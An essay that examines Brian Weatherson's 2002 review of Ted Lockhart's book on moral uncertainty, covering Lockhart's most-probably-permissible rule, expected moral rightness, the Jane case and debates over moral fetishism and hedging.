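# Brian Weatherson's 2002 review of Ted Lockhart's Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences

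## Lockhart's rule and how the review presents it

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right that comes from doubt about which moral claims are true, rather than from ignorance of the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice could know all of this and still be unsure whether it is permissible to eat out, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. Philosophers express such doubt as a credence, a degree of confidence in a claim from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true).

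*Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (Lockhart, 2000) applied decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, to people in Alice's position. Catholic theologians had argued over a version of the problem centuries earlier. Jansenists such as Pascal wanted people to be nearly certain that an act was permissible before doing it, while the Jesuits were less strict. Analytic philosophers had written only a handful of papers on the problem before Lockhart's book, and Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, dates the recent interest to that book. Brian Weatherson (2002) reviewed it in *Mind* (volume 111, pages 693–696) and concluded that nobody has to follow Lockhart's rule unless they want to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be.

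Weatherson introduces the rule through Peter Singer, the philosopher who has long argued that people should not eat meat and should give more to famine relief. Many readers are sceptical of Singer, but even a sceptic can have some moral doubt about eating sirloin or spending frivolously, while hardly anyone thinks it wrong to eat tofu curry or write a cheque to Oxfam. Lockhart's main principle, as Weatherson states it, is that we should do whatever we are most confident is morally permissible. Under this most-probably-permissible rule, someone with credence 0.95 that eating the sirloin is permissible, and credence 1 that eating the tofu is, should eat the tofu, even though she thinks Singer is almost certainly wrong.

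Lockhart's formulation is close to this. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, quote it from page 26 of the book: a decision-maker in moral uncertainty "should (rationally) choose some action that has the maximum probability of being" morally right. Lockhart wrote "right" where Weatherson has "permissible", but Barry and Tomlin note that Lockhart equates the two. The word "rationally" matters more than this difference, because Weatherson's main complaint concerns what sort of "should" this is.

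Moral hedging is choosing a morally safer act because an unlikely moral view might be true. The obvious alternative, which Lockhart labelled "My Favourite Theory", is to act only on the moral theory one finds most plausible. Barry and Tomlin illustrate the difference with Sue, who is 51% confident that abortion is permissible and 49% confident that it is a wrong akin to murder. My Favourite Theory allows Sue to have the abortion, but Lockhart's rule does not, because she is sure that carrying the pregnancy to term is permissible.

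Lockhart endorses that argument. In Weatherson's summary it needs only two premises: that not having an abortion is almost certainly permissible in everyday cases (extreme fetal deformity may be an exception), and that the woman has some doubt about whether having one is permissible. If she wants to do what is most probably permissible, she should therefore not have one. Even a small doubt is enough, provided it exceeds any doubt she has about continuing the pregnancy. Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, objects that Lockhart gets this result by assuming that only moral norms count. A woman who finds the case against abortion unconvincing may grant that whatever moral reasons she has count against it, and still have much stronger reasons of self-interest for it. Moller accepts that the risk of serious wrongdoing gives her a reason against abortion, but he holds that other considerations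 can outweigh it, which is a much weaker conclusion than Lockhart wanted.

The book also discusses patient confidentiality, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* and, briefly, charitable giving. Weatherson says these case studies share the idea that people who cannot agree on what is right might still agree on what to do in their uncertainty, so applied ethicists could give sound practical advice without first settling disputes that look intractable. This holds most clearly where one option is permissible on every view that anyone in the discussion takes seriously. In other cases, the rule's advice depends on how much credence each person gives to each view, and people who disagree about ethics will usually differ in those credences too.

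### Three amendments

The rule as stated considers how likely an act is to be wrong but ignores how wrong it would be. In the first amendment Weatherson lists, Lockhart corrects this by saying that if moral rightness comes in degrees, we should maximise expected moral rightness. An act's expected rightness is the sum of its degrees of rightness on each moral view, each multiplied by one's credence in that view. If *cᵢ* is one's credence in view *i* and *rᵢ(a)* is the rightness of act *a* on that view, this sum is Σ *cᵢ rᵢ(a)*.

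The change can reverse the verdict, as a made-up example shows. Suppose someone divides her credence between two moral views and must choose between two acts, which she can score on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| | View 1 (credence 0.6) | View 2 (credence 0.4) | Probability of being the best act | Expected moral rightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Act B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.94 |

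Act A is more likely to be the best act. But if View 1 is true, B is only slightly worse, and if View 2 is true, A is as bad as an act can be on this scale. Expected rightness therefore favours B by a wide margin (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94). The example assumes that only the best act is permissible. If a score of 0.9 were enough, B would be permissible on both views and the original rule would pick it too.

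Barry and Tomlin give a more dramatic case, in which the best choice is an act the agent knows to be wrong. Sue can kill one person to save ten who are drowning, mildly harm one person to save eight, or do nothing. She divides her credence roughly equally between a consequentialist theory and a theory that gives weight to the difference between doing and allowing harm. Killing scores 0 on the consequentialist theory and −20 on the other, doing nothing scores −20 and 0, and the mild harm scores −2 on both. The most-probably-permissible rule ranks the mild harm last, since it has no chance of being permissible. But its expected score is −2, while each of the other options has an expected score of −10, and Barry and Tomlin plausibly think that Sue should choose it.

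Lockhart's next amendment is for people who cannot work out which act maximises expected rightness, perhaps because they have no clear access to their own credences. They should choose the act that most probably maximises it or, more generally, the act with the highest expected expected rightness. An act's expected expected rightness is the average of its possible expected rightness values, weighted by their probabilities. The two formulations can diverge for the same reason that A and B did, because the act most likely to maximise expected rightness may have very low expected rightness if it doesn't. Weatherson says that one might quibble with the amendments, and with this one in particular, but doesn't say what the quibble is.

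The remaining amendment applies the rule to courses of action rather than single acts. A likely reason is that a person may be almost certain that keeping the money from any one pay packet is permissible, but far less certain that never giving anything away is. Lockhart's book includes a chapter called "Long-Run Morality", a chapter on degrees of rightness, and an appendix on decisions with uncertain probabilities.

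Reviewers disagree about how important expected rightness is to Lockhart's book. Weatherson treats it as one of three amendments, none of which affects the core philosophical issues. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, treats it as the conclusion of the book's main line of argument. Lockhart's text better supports Sepielli's description of how the book proceeds. Barry and Tomlin quote a later principle, from page 82, that a choice is rational if and only if its expected degree of moral rightness is at least as great as that of any alternative. They take this to be the view Lockhart actually holds once he stops sorting acts simply into right and wrong.

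Still, Weatherson's simpler statement of the rule is largely fair to the book. If every act scores either 1 (permissible) or 0 (not), an act's expected rightness is the probability that it is permissible, so the simple rule is a special case of the general one. The two rules also agree whenever some option is fully right on every view under consideration, as eating tofu and sending the cheque to Oxfam are for most people. Weatherson's objection, if it succeeds, applies to both rules, because both make what a person should do depend on her credences in moral views.

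### Comparing rightness across theories

The table above puts the scores from both views on one scale, as if a point of rightness on View 1 were worth a point on View 2. Weatherson does not raise the question of what could justify this. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the problem to exchange rates between currencies. Moral theories typically contain nothing about how their evaluations compare with those of their rivals, so having some credence in each of two theories does not commit anyone to an exchange rate between them. Gustafsson's example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. If one unit of the sum counts for as much as one unit of the average, average utilitarianism will make almost no difference to most choices, but any other rate looks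 arbitrary.

Lockhart's answer was the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which MacAskill and colleagues quote from page 84 of the book. In any given situation, we should treat the best available acts according to different theories as equally right, and the worst as equally bad. The exception is that if all the available acts are equally right on some theory, they all count as maximally right. MacAskill and colleagues liken this to an election in which each voter scores the candidates from, say, 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. Lockhart himself defended the principle as fair competition among theories, like counting every vote equally however strongly the voters feel.

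In the 2006 review, Sepielli objected that the principle requires us to treat theories equally even when they have different amounts of rightness at stake. In the constructed example, the difference between A and B on View 1 is slight, 1 against 0.9. Lockhart's principle stretches it to the full width of the scale, so that A scores 1 and B scores 0. On View 2, A already scores 0 and B scores 1. Expected rightness is now 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the same as the probabilities that the simple rule used, so the rule favors A instead of B. The same thing happens in every choice between two acts, so in those choices the principle that was meant to make the first amendment workable removes the sensitivity to stakes that the amendment was supposed to add.

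Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, added that the ranking of two acts comes to depend on which other acts are available. The example shows this if we add an act C that scores 0 on View 1 and 0.5 on View 2. C is worse than B on both views, so nobody should choose it. But C sets the bottom of View 1's scale, which returns B's score on that view to 0.9, and B again beats A, by 0.94 to 0.6.

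Sepielli also called the principle arbitrary, asking why it should equalise the maximum and the minimum rather than the maximum and the mean. MacAskill and colleagues agree that Lockhart gave no good reason, and they point out that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. Still, they think that where there is no fact about how two theories compare, it makes some sense to give each theory influence in proportion to one's credence in it, though they argue that scaling based on the variance of each theory's scores does this better. According to Tarsney, nobody in the later literature has defended Lockhart's version.

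Leaving all this out does not weaken Weatherson's argument, because if people don't have to follow the rule, it doesn't matter how they would calculate with it. But the omission makes the rule look more workable in the review than it is in the book.

### Consequences that might refute the rule

Even the simple rule has implications that many people will find hard to accept. Weatherson calls them so striking that "we might fear for its refutation by a quick modus tollens", an argument that rejects a claim because it implies something false. If the rule implies that nearly everyone must give up meat and most of their spending money, and they don't have to, then the rule is mistaken.

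According to Weatherson, Lockhart does not discuss vegetarianism and accepts the rule's implications for abortion. He has a way to avoid its implications for charity (page 109 of the book). Some people think it probable enough that giving away a great deal would be seriously wrong, because they have such strong obligations to themselves and those closest to them. Large donations are not the safe option for them, so the rule does not recommend giving that much. A similar reply would not work for vegetarianism, because hardly anyone believes they have a duty to avoid tofu.

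Barry and Tomlin test the escape on a comfortably off woman who has just received $30,000. She is 99% convinced that she may do as she likes with it, and has 1% credence in Singer's view that she must give it all away, though she thinks that even on that view keeping it would be only a minor wrong. Lockhart's rule requires her to give it all away. Maximising expected rightness does not help her, because giving everything is fully permissible on both of the views she takes seriously. Barry and Tomlin reply to Lockhart that many people, like her, have no credence in a duty not to give. They add that even someone who believes she must put her family first will normally think she may give away most of a windfall.

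The second reply is stronger than it may look. Suppose we change the case so that the woman has credence 0.01 in Singer's view, 0.02 in a view on which giving away the whole sum would wrong her family, and 0.97 in the view that she may choose freely. Giving it all away is then permissible with probability 0.98 and keeping it all with probability 0.99, so Lockhart's escape succeeds on the simple rule. But giving away $25,000, if her family can easily spare it, is also permissible with probability 0.99. Lockhart's own amendment then largely blocks his escape. Once rightness comes in degrees, giving $25,000 has greater expected rightness than keeping the money, because it comes much closer to what Singer asks.

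So the quick refutation has some merit. Weatherson does not rest his case on it, and this seems wise, because an argument from unwelcome consequences won't persuade a reader who is willing to welcome them, as Lockhart is over abortion. Weatherson offers what he calls a more direct reason for doubt, that it is unclear what kind of norm the rule is supposed to be. He introduces a woman named Jane, who visits a sick friend against her own newly acquired moral beliefs.

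## The case of Jane and the force of "should"

Jane is on the subway, going to visit a friend in hospital, when a fellow passenger convinces her that morality requires an impersonal concern for the whole world. She now believes she ought to find the patient who most needs a visitor and see that person instead. But at the hospital, her wish to see her friend proves stronger than her new belief, and she visits her friend, feeling a little guilty. Weatherson asks us to assume that the stranger was wrong and that visiting the friend was right. The question is then what objection anyone could have to her visit.

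Lockhart called his rule a norm of rational action. Weatherson thinks that in practice it is neither that nor a moral norm, and he uses Jane to argue for this:

1. Jane broke the rule, because she did not do what she thought most likely to be permissible.
2. Her act was not immoral. She did the right thing, and she did it out of care for her friend, which is the right reason.
3. Her act was not prudentially irrational, since she did what she believed would best satisfy her desires.
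4. If anything about Jane deserves criticism, it is her resolve and not her act. Even that is doubtful, because refusing to abandon a friend so hastily may be good sense.
5. So a person can break the rule without doing anything open to criticism, and the rule should not guide action.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that an act neither immoral nor imprudent has no other fault the rule might identify. Most of the replies are objections to this assumption.

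Reversing the stipulation that the stranger was wrong does not help Lockhart much, though the stipulation may seem unfair. If the stranger was right, Jane acted wrongly by leaving the neediest patient alone. But a passenger who never heard the argument and went to see her own friend would have acted wrongly in the same way, and Lockhart needs a fault that Jane has and this passenger lacks.

### Does Jane break the rule?

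Jane clearly breaks the simple rule, but her case has little to do with hedging, which means giving weight to a view one thinks unlikely. Jane fails to act on a view she thinks likely. She therefore violates My Favourite Theory, which rules out hedging, just as she violates Lockhart's rule. If the case succeeds, it counts against any demand that people always follow their own moral judgement, but it does not show that moral beliefs don't matter. Tarsney defends the more modest claim that someone who justifiably believes that morality requires an act has some reason to do it, and that a partial belief gives her a reason that grows with her credence. Jane could have had such a reason and still been right to visit her friend, because other reasons can outweigh it.

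Under Lockhart's expected-rightness version of the rule, whether Jane breaks it depends on stakes that the review does not give. Suppose she has credence 0.8 in the stranger's view and 0.2 in the ordinary view that she owes her friend the visit. On the stranger's view, visiting the neediest patient scores 1 and visiting her friend scores 0.9, since a sick person gets some comfort either way. On the ordinary view, visiting her friend scores 1 and letting her down scores 0. Visiting the friend then has an expected rightness of 0.92, against 0.8 for visiting the neediest patient, so Jane does what the rule requires. She breaks it only if visiting the friend scores below 0.75 on the stranger's view. Weatherson could get this result by making the other patient's need desperate, but that would make it harder to see Jane's choice as plain good sense.

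MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the rule should use the credences a person has or the ones she ought to have. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, argues against relying on a person's confidence alone. It would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he felt sure of his moral views, when what matters is how well grounded they were. People also do not normally decide what to do by examining their own beliefs. Someone who is sure that it is raining takes an umbrella because it is raining, not because she believes that it is. Sepielli therefore wants the rule to use probabilities that do not depend on anyone's confidence.

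If he is right, Jane may not have broken even the simple rule. One conversation with a stranger is weak support for giving up a view of friendship that most people share. But this reply works only for the case as told. Weatherson could change the case so that the passenger gives an excellent argument for a false conclusion, and it is less clear that we would then forgive Jane so readily. A reviewer of Weatherson's 2019 book *Normative Externalism*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is willing to grant that there is nothing good in itself about following standards one merely happens to accept, but finds this harder to believe about standards that it is rational to accept. I suspect that much of the sympathy for Jane comes from how little reason she had to change her mind.

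### Acting against one's own judgement

Suppose Jane's evidence does support her new belief, and the stakes are high enough for her to break every version of the rule. Her act may still be neither immoral nor imprudent, but she has done something she thinks she ought not to do. Her choice seems not to cohere with her judgement. In its simplest form, the enkratic principle is that if you believe you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.

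Tarsney rests much of his case for the relevance of moral beliefs on this principle, but he thinks the simple form needs repair, citing a counterexample from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood. Someone is 99.9% confident that an act will save one life and have no other important effects, but there is a 0.1% risk that it will destroy a city and kill a million people. Doing nothing is harmless. She believes that the act will turn out best, so the simple principle requires it, even though the expected net loss is about 999 lives. Wedgwood would instead require the option with the greatest expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. Tarsney also offers a more cautious version, on which the belief still creates a requirement unless the person's remaining doubts give her strong enough reasons against the act. The doubts in this example are about facts,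 but if moral doubts work the same way, a demand for coherence leads naturally to something like Lockhart's rule.

Weatherson's premise about prudence relies on a different idea of rationality, which Tarsney calls Humean. On this view, a rational person does what she believes will best satisfy her desires. Tarsney tests the idea on Simon, a would-be ascetic who believes fasting in the desert is the better choice, but that endless partying would best satisfy his desires. Tarsney thinks fasting is more rational for Simon because he could justify it to himself, whereas he would have to see himself as weak-willed if he partied. Simon is in the same position as Jane, yet readers are likely to reach the opposite verdict about him, perhaps because few of them care much for endless partying, while nearly everyone approves of visiting a sick friend.

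Tarsney makes a similar complaint about the case of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think Huck deserves full praise. (MacAskill and colleagues attribute an argument from Huck to Weatherson's review, but the review uses Jane's case, not Huck's.) Tarsney imagines another Huck, who correctly believes that people should maximise happiness, but whose teachers have given him good but misleading evidence that slavery does so. We would be just as glad that this Huck helps Jim, but nobody would conclude that factual beliefs are irrelevant to what it is rational to do. I find this persuasive. We can approve of what someone did without thinking it was rational for her to do it, and this applies to Jane's visit too.

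Even if Jane is incoherent, the fault may not lie in her act. On one reading of the enkratic principle, a person who believes she ought to do something must do it. On a looser reading, she must either do it or give up the belief. Jane could have met the looser demand by deciding at the hospital door that the stranger was wrong. Weatherson already comes close to this view when he allows that we may criticise something about Jane but not her visit.

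Tarsney leans towards the stricter reading, because a person can choose an act by reasoning from her belief that she ought to do it, but cannot give up the belief by reasoning from her failure to choose the act. He mostly avoids the dispute by considering only people whose beliefs are conclusively justified. They cannot rationally give up the belief, so both readings require them to do the act. The coherence objection is therefore strong against a Jane who has excellent evidence for her new view, but much weaker against the Jane in the review.

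### The morally conscientious agent

MacAskill and colleagues cite the review as a source of the worry that there is no distinctive "ought" for morally uncertain people. They reply with the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters as much as human welfare and that it doesn't matter at all. If she splits the drug, both patients will live at slightly less than half of full health. Splitting it is slightly wrong on either view, but giving all of it to one patient would be extremely wrong on one view or the other. It seems Susan should split it. Yet she is certain that splitting it is not the morally right act, and deciding to do it gives her no reason to change her moral views. So there must be a sense of "should" that differs from the one in the moral theories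 she is considering.

They offer more than one account of this "should". It could be a second level of moral obligation, which applies when people are unsure about the first. In the account they develop most fully, "should" refers to what it would be rational for a morally conscientious agent to do. Such an agent does her best to find out what is right. She prefers doing right to doing wrong, is generally indifferent between acts that are both right, and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. Given these preferences and her credences, ordinary decision theory applies to her moral choices as it does to her other choices.

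Their simplest example is a diner choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she also finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and equally good if it doesn't, which decision theorists call dominance. A conscientious diner should therefore order the risotto, and she can work this out without knowing her exact credences or how wrong the foie gras might be.

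Weatherson would find it harder to excuse the diner than Jane, because the diner has no sick friend and nothing she cares about favours the foie gras. Even a faint preference for avoiding wrongdoing would break the tie in favour of the risotto. Weatherson can still say that a diner without that preference makes no mistake if she orders the foie gras, since it satisfies her desires just as well as the risotto. MacAskill and colleagues think it very clear that she would be acting inappropriately in some sense. But if the explanation is that the risotto better satisfies her preferences about right and wrong, that explanation does not apply to a diner who has no such preferences.

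MacAskill and colleagues have a further reply for people who don't care about moral risk. Anyone who takes a great moral risk does something that a conscientious and rational person with the same credences would not do, and in that respect acts less than fully virtuously. Whether an act meets this standard doesn't depend on the person's motives. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives the correct change only because it is good for business, still does what an honest person would do. Jane fell short of the standard in one respect. But MacAskill and colleagues also allow a separate assessment of whether a person's concerns match what is in fact morally important, and Jane did well on that assessment.

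This gives Lockhart's rule some force for Jane, but less than he wanted. Conscientiousness, as they define it, depends on how well a person's preferences fit her moral beliefs, so someone with terrible beliefs could be very conscientious. It may still be a good quality, but it cannot be the only thing that matters in deciding what Jane should have done.

### Makins and desires on a supposition

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, questions whether decision theory can support a rule of this kind. Decision theory usually concerns instrumental rationality, which is about achieving one's ends, whatever they are. If you want coffee and believe that you need hot water to make it, it is rational to heat some water, but you have no such reason if you don't want coffee. A rule that maximises expected choiceworthiness, however, takes its values from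 moral theories rather than from the person choosing. Makins argues that it must therefore either require people to care only about morality, which goes beyond instrumental rationality, or assume that they do, which is unrealistic. Most people compromise between morality and their own interests, to differing degrees.

His alternative keeps the structure of the rule and replaces each theory's values with the agent's desires on the supposition that the theory is true:

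ED(*Aᵢ*) = Σⱼ *d*(*Aᵢ* | *Tⱼ*) · *P*(*Tⱼ*)

*P*(*Tⱼ*) is the agent's credence in moral theory *Tⱼ*, and *d*(*Aᵢ* | *Tⱼ*) is how much she desires option *Aᵢ*, all things considered, supposing that *Tⱼ* is true. She should choose the option with the highest expected desirability, ED. Since every value measures the strength of one person's desires, she does not need an exchange rate between theories. If a choice is enormously important according to a theory she thinks very unlikely, that importance cannot determine what she does unless she would care that much if the theory were true.

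To see how the formula works, suppose that two new diners both like foie gras a little more than risotto. Each has credence 0.7 that eating it is permissible and 0.3 that it is seriously wrong. Both value the risotto at 8 in either case. (The numbers are made up.)

| | Desire for foie gras if permissible | Desire for foie gras if seriously wrong | ED of foie gras | ED of risotto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
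| Cares a lot about morality | 10 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Cares a little about morality | 10 | 9 | 9.7 | 8 |

The diner who cares a lot should hedge, even though she thinks foie gras is probably permissible, while the one who cares only a little should order it. Makins would not call the second diner irrational, though he accepts that people may deserve moral criticism for their preferences and the choices that follow from them.

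Jane is like the diner who cares a little. She wants to see her friend even supposing the stranger is right, so Makins's rule permits the visit, which agrees with Weatherson's premise about prudence. On both accounts, the force of "should" depends on what the person wants. But Makins leaves more room for hedging, because a person's moral credences can affect what it is rational for her to do even if she doesn't put morality first. If her desires would change enough on the supposition that an unlikely moral view is true, it can be rational for her to play safe. Neither account would satisfy Tarsney, who denies that rationality is only a matter of satisfying desires.

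The formula also shows when moral uncertainty makes no difference. Suppose the strength of a person's desire for each option does not depend on which moral theory she imagines to be true. Then, for any given option, *d*(*Aᵢ* | *Tⱼ*) has the same value under every theory, and because her credences add up to 1, the option's expected desirability equals that value. This is the position of someone who visits a friend purely out of affection and would want to just as much whatever morality required. Instrumental rationality does not require her to have any other desire, though morality might. Weatherson considers the suggestion that Jane had a moral responsibility to want to do the right thing.

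## The desire to do right, whatever it is

On this suggestion, Jane's fault is that she didn't want to do the right thing. If she had wanted to, visiting her friend would have been irrational, given what she had come to believe. She therefore acted against a desire she should have had, and her act was right only by luck. Lockhart compares people who do right against their better judgement to gamblers who stake their life savings on a long shot and win, but whose bet was still unwise (page 34 of the book).

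Weatherson allows that anyone who believes in this responsibility will conclude that Jane was irrational. He may be conceding too much. Someone who ought to care about her brother, but doesn't, is unkind when she ignores his calls, but she may still be rational. Similarly, if Jane ought to have wanted to do right and didn't, she had a moral failing, but her visit could still make sense given the desires she had. She would still deserve criticism for the moral failing, however, and Weatherson thinks her action is immune from criticism. So he has to deny that she ought to have wanted to do right.

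### Wanting the right thing

"Wanting to do the right thing" can mean two things, which philosophers distinguish with the Latin terms de re and de dicto. According to Hicks's *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, a person desires to do the right act de re if she wants to do some act and that act is in fact right, whether or not she thinks of it as right. She desires it de dicto if she wants to do the right act under that description, which she can do without knowing which act it is. In Hicks's examples, people have an obligation to give their spare money to charity. Alicia has only the de re desire. She just wants to give her money away and seldom thinks about obligations. Albert has only the de dicto desire. He wants to meet his obligations, but he isn't sure that this is one of them and would rather spend the money on himself.

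Jane resembles Alicia. She wants to see her friend, and doing so is right. Weatherson agrees that a moral agent may well have a responsibility to want to do things like visit sick friends, help people in need and avoid harming others. But he denies that she has any responsibility to desire the right act de dicto, that is, to want to do what is right, whatever it is. He thinks she would be a worse moral agent if that desire motivated many of her actions. In his view, Jane should visit her friend because she cares about her friend.

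Weatherson here relies on Michael Smith, who called the de dicto desire a fetish in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith was arguing against motivational externalism, the view that a moral judgement motivates someone only with the help of a separate desire. When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. Smith argued that externalists can explain this only by attributing to such people a standing desire to do right de dicto, from which they derive all their more specific concerns. He objected that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of those they love, and that caring only about doing what one believes to be right is "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue". Philosophers have since used the charge more widely. Lerm (2024) explains in *What is moral fetishism?* that it is a popular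 argument against the Kantian view that an act deserves praise when someone does it because it is right.

The distinction shows why Weatherson rejects the comparison with gamblers. A gambler wants to back the winner, whichever horse that is, so a bet on a horse that is unlikely to win is unlikely to get him what he wants. Jane expects her visit to get her what she wants, even if she thinks visiting is unlikely to be right. She is more like someone who bets a pound on her niece's horse out of affection, which is no mistake even if the odds turn out to be terrible. Weatherson adds that the gambler *should* want to back the winner, whichever it is, but that Jane need not want to do what is right, whatever that is.

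Weatherson therefore concludes that Jane "may be prudentially required" to follow Lockhart's rule if she has the de dicto desire. Even then she might not be required to follow it, because she could have a stronger desire to see her friend. Without the de dicto desire, she is not required to follow the rule, and no normative standard requires her to have that desire. Which version of the rule suits her depends on exactly what she wants. If any permissible act would satisfy her completely, she should follow the simple rule, because her chance of satisfaction is the probability that her act is permissible. If she minds grave wrongs more than slight ones, maximising expected rightness will serve her better.

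### Caring about what might matter

The review assumes that only a de dicto desire could make Lockhart's rule binding on Jane. Sepielli (2016) challenges an assumption of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*. He was responding to Weatherson's argument against hedging in *Running Risks Morally* (2014), which uses the example of Martha, who is fairly confident that she may eat steak. Weatherson argued that because Martha does not value the cow's interests, she could not turn the steak down for the cow's sake and would have to be moved by morality as such.

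Sepielli replies that this treats valuing as all or nothing. If Martha has credence 0.5 that she has moral reasons not to cause animal suffering, the suffering itself can move her, though less than it would if she were certain. How much it moves her will also depend on her attitude to moral risk. People ordinarily act on partial beliefs, as when they drive to a shop that might be closed. Moral doubt is also often about how much something matters rather than whether it matters. A medical review board may be sure that patients' autonomy and well-being both matter, but unsure how to weigh one against the other. Its members can be moved by both without caring about rightness as such.

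If someone asked Martha why she was not eating the steak, she would probably say that eating it might be seriously wrong, which makes it sound as if wrongness moves her. Sepielli thinks she would say this because of how conversation works. If she mentioned only the cow, people would assume she was sure that cows matter, and she would not want to defend that claim. This is plausible, but if what people say about their reasons is a poor guide to their motives, it cannot show that Martha is moved by the cow either.

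Smith's own later work supports Sepielli. In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, first published in 2002, Smith (2004) notes that people can be more or less confident in their value judgements, and says that a rational person can act on such a judgement without a further desire to do whatever she values. According to Lenman's (2003) summary of the paper in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, how strongly it is rational to be motivated depends both on one's confidence and on how important one judges the thing to be. Sometimes faint confidence in something very important should prevail over great confidence in something minor, and sometimes the reverse. Smith used this against non-cognitivism, which identifies value judgements with desires, because he thought desires lack the structure to represent both confidence and importance. Lenman thinks non-cognitivists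 can meet the challenge, but he accepts the observation behind it.

The expected-rightness version of Lockhart's rule combines confidence and importance by multiplying them, though this is only one way to do so. Credence 0.1 in something of importance 30 gives 3, which outweighs the 1.8 from credence 0.9 in something of importance 2. If the unlikely consideration had importance 10, it would give only 1 and be outweighed. Smith's observation does not commit him to multiplication, but it allows uncertain moral beliefs to move people who have no de dicto desire to do right. According to Sepielli, Smith finds this no more fetishistic than being moved by beliefs one is sure of. So Smith, from whom Weatherson took the charge of fetishism, does not apply it to everyone who acts on moral doubt.

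People can also have moral concerns that are more specific than right and wrong. Philosophers call a moral concept thick if it describes an act as well as evaluating it, as "cowardly" and "cruel" do. Weatherson accepted in 2014 that it is not fetishistic to avoid an act because it might be cowardly, but added that a small chance of a small vice is easily outweighed. Sepielli answers that some thick concerns are much weightier. He says that when he first became persuaded that moral uncertainty matters, he was moved by the wish not to commit anything like murder, or not to wrong anyone severely. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent who is sure that compassion is a virtue but unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice. She has a good reason to choose a compassionate act over a macho one, and she can see it without thinking about rightness.

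These replies show that Weatherson is too restrictive when he says that Jane may have to follow the rule if she has the de dicto desire, "but not otherwise". Someone whose concern for animals is proportionate to her credence that they matter may have to hedge to satisfy her own desires. Makins's formula requires only desires of this sort, and Jane probably has some of them too. By Weatherson's own account, she may have a responsibility to want to help people in need, who include the neediest patient in the hospital. But the replies don't apply to people whose concerns stay the same whatever they come to believe about morality. Criticising those people requires showing that their concerns ought to change.

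### Whether a good person needs the desire

Weatherson thinks nobody has to have the de dicto desire, mainly because Jane would be a worse person if many of her actions came from it. But a motive can be bad to rely on every day and still be good to have in reserve. Sepielli finds it attractive to act directly on what makes acts right when you are confident about what that is, and to aim at doing what is right when you aren't. Smith's complaint was about people whose *only* ultimate motive is rightness, and someone who follows this pattern has plenty of others.

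Sepielli also asks what critics would have a morally uncertain person do instead. He says that if she doesn't act on some norm for dealing with her uncertainty, she has to take a "leap of faith", which seems reckless by her own standards and so no better as a motive. Critics might reply that people who were never uncertain would have better motives than either. But then the problem is the uncertainty rather than the norm. Sepielli's argument works better for someone who is torn and guesses than for Jane, who acts out of affection for a friend.

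In any case, showing that the desire is acceptable does not show that anyone must have it, and the review needs only the claim that it is optional. Hicks comes closer to denying this. Hicks starts from the view that an act has moral worth, and so deserves praise, only if the person responds properly to moral reasons. If hedging were fetishistic, the hedger would be responding to the wrong reasons ("zealotry") or failing to respond to the right ones ("apathy"). Hicks argues that she need not do either:

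1. Obstacles to doing right create moral reasons. If a corrupt representative stands in the way of just laws, constituents have a reason to vote that person out or, if they can't, to find another way to lobby.
2. Moral uncertainty is an obstacle too, because it makes it hard to do the right thing except by accident.
3. If a person cannot resolve her uncertainty, she has a reason to adopt the next-best strategy, and sometimes that strategy is hedging.
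4. Hedging usually involves aiming to act permissibly, so she can have a moral reason to have that aim, which is a de dicto desire.

Hicks adds that someone who has such a reason and doesn't hedge is guilty of apathy. If so, there is a standard by which some people ought to have the de dicto desire. But Hicks also says that a reason to hedge is decisive only relative to a "target action", such as acting permissibly. Jane's aim was to see her friend. The reason is decisive for her only if she should have been aiming to act permissibly, and Weatherson and Lockhart disagree about whether she should have had that aim.

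Still, Hicks makes the desire look much less strange. Fatima is deciding whether to fail a student for plagiarism, which would be fair but might not be in the student's best interest. She says she "just wants to do the right thing". Anthony says the same about whether to set his cat on fire for fun. Anthony is horrifying, but Hicks says this is because he has no limits on what he might count as right. Fatima cares about fairness and about her student, and these concerns can be why she wants to find the right answer.

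MacAskill and colleagues argue more directly against treating the desire to do right as optional. They think the fetishism objection offers a false choice between caring about rightness and caring about what makes acts right. Someone would be deficient if she cared only about rightness, or only about things like well-being and promises. The two concerns need not conflict. If a conscientious agent thinks that causing suffering might be a major wrong and that breaking a promise might be a minor one, she will also mind the suffering itself more than the broken promise.

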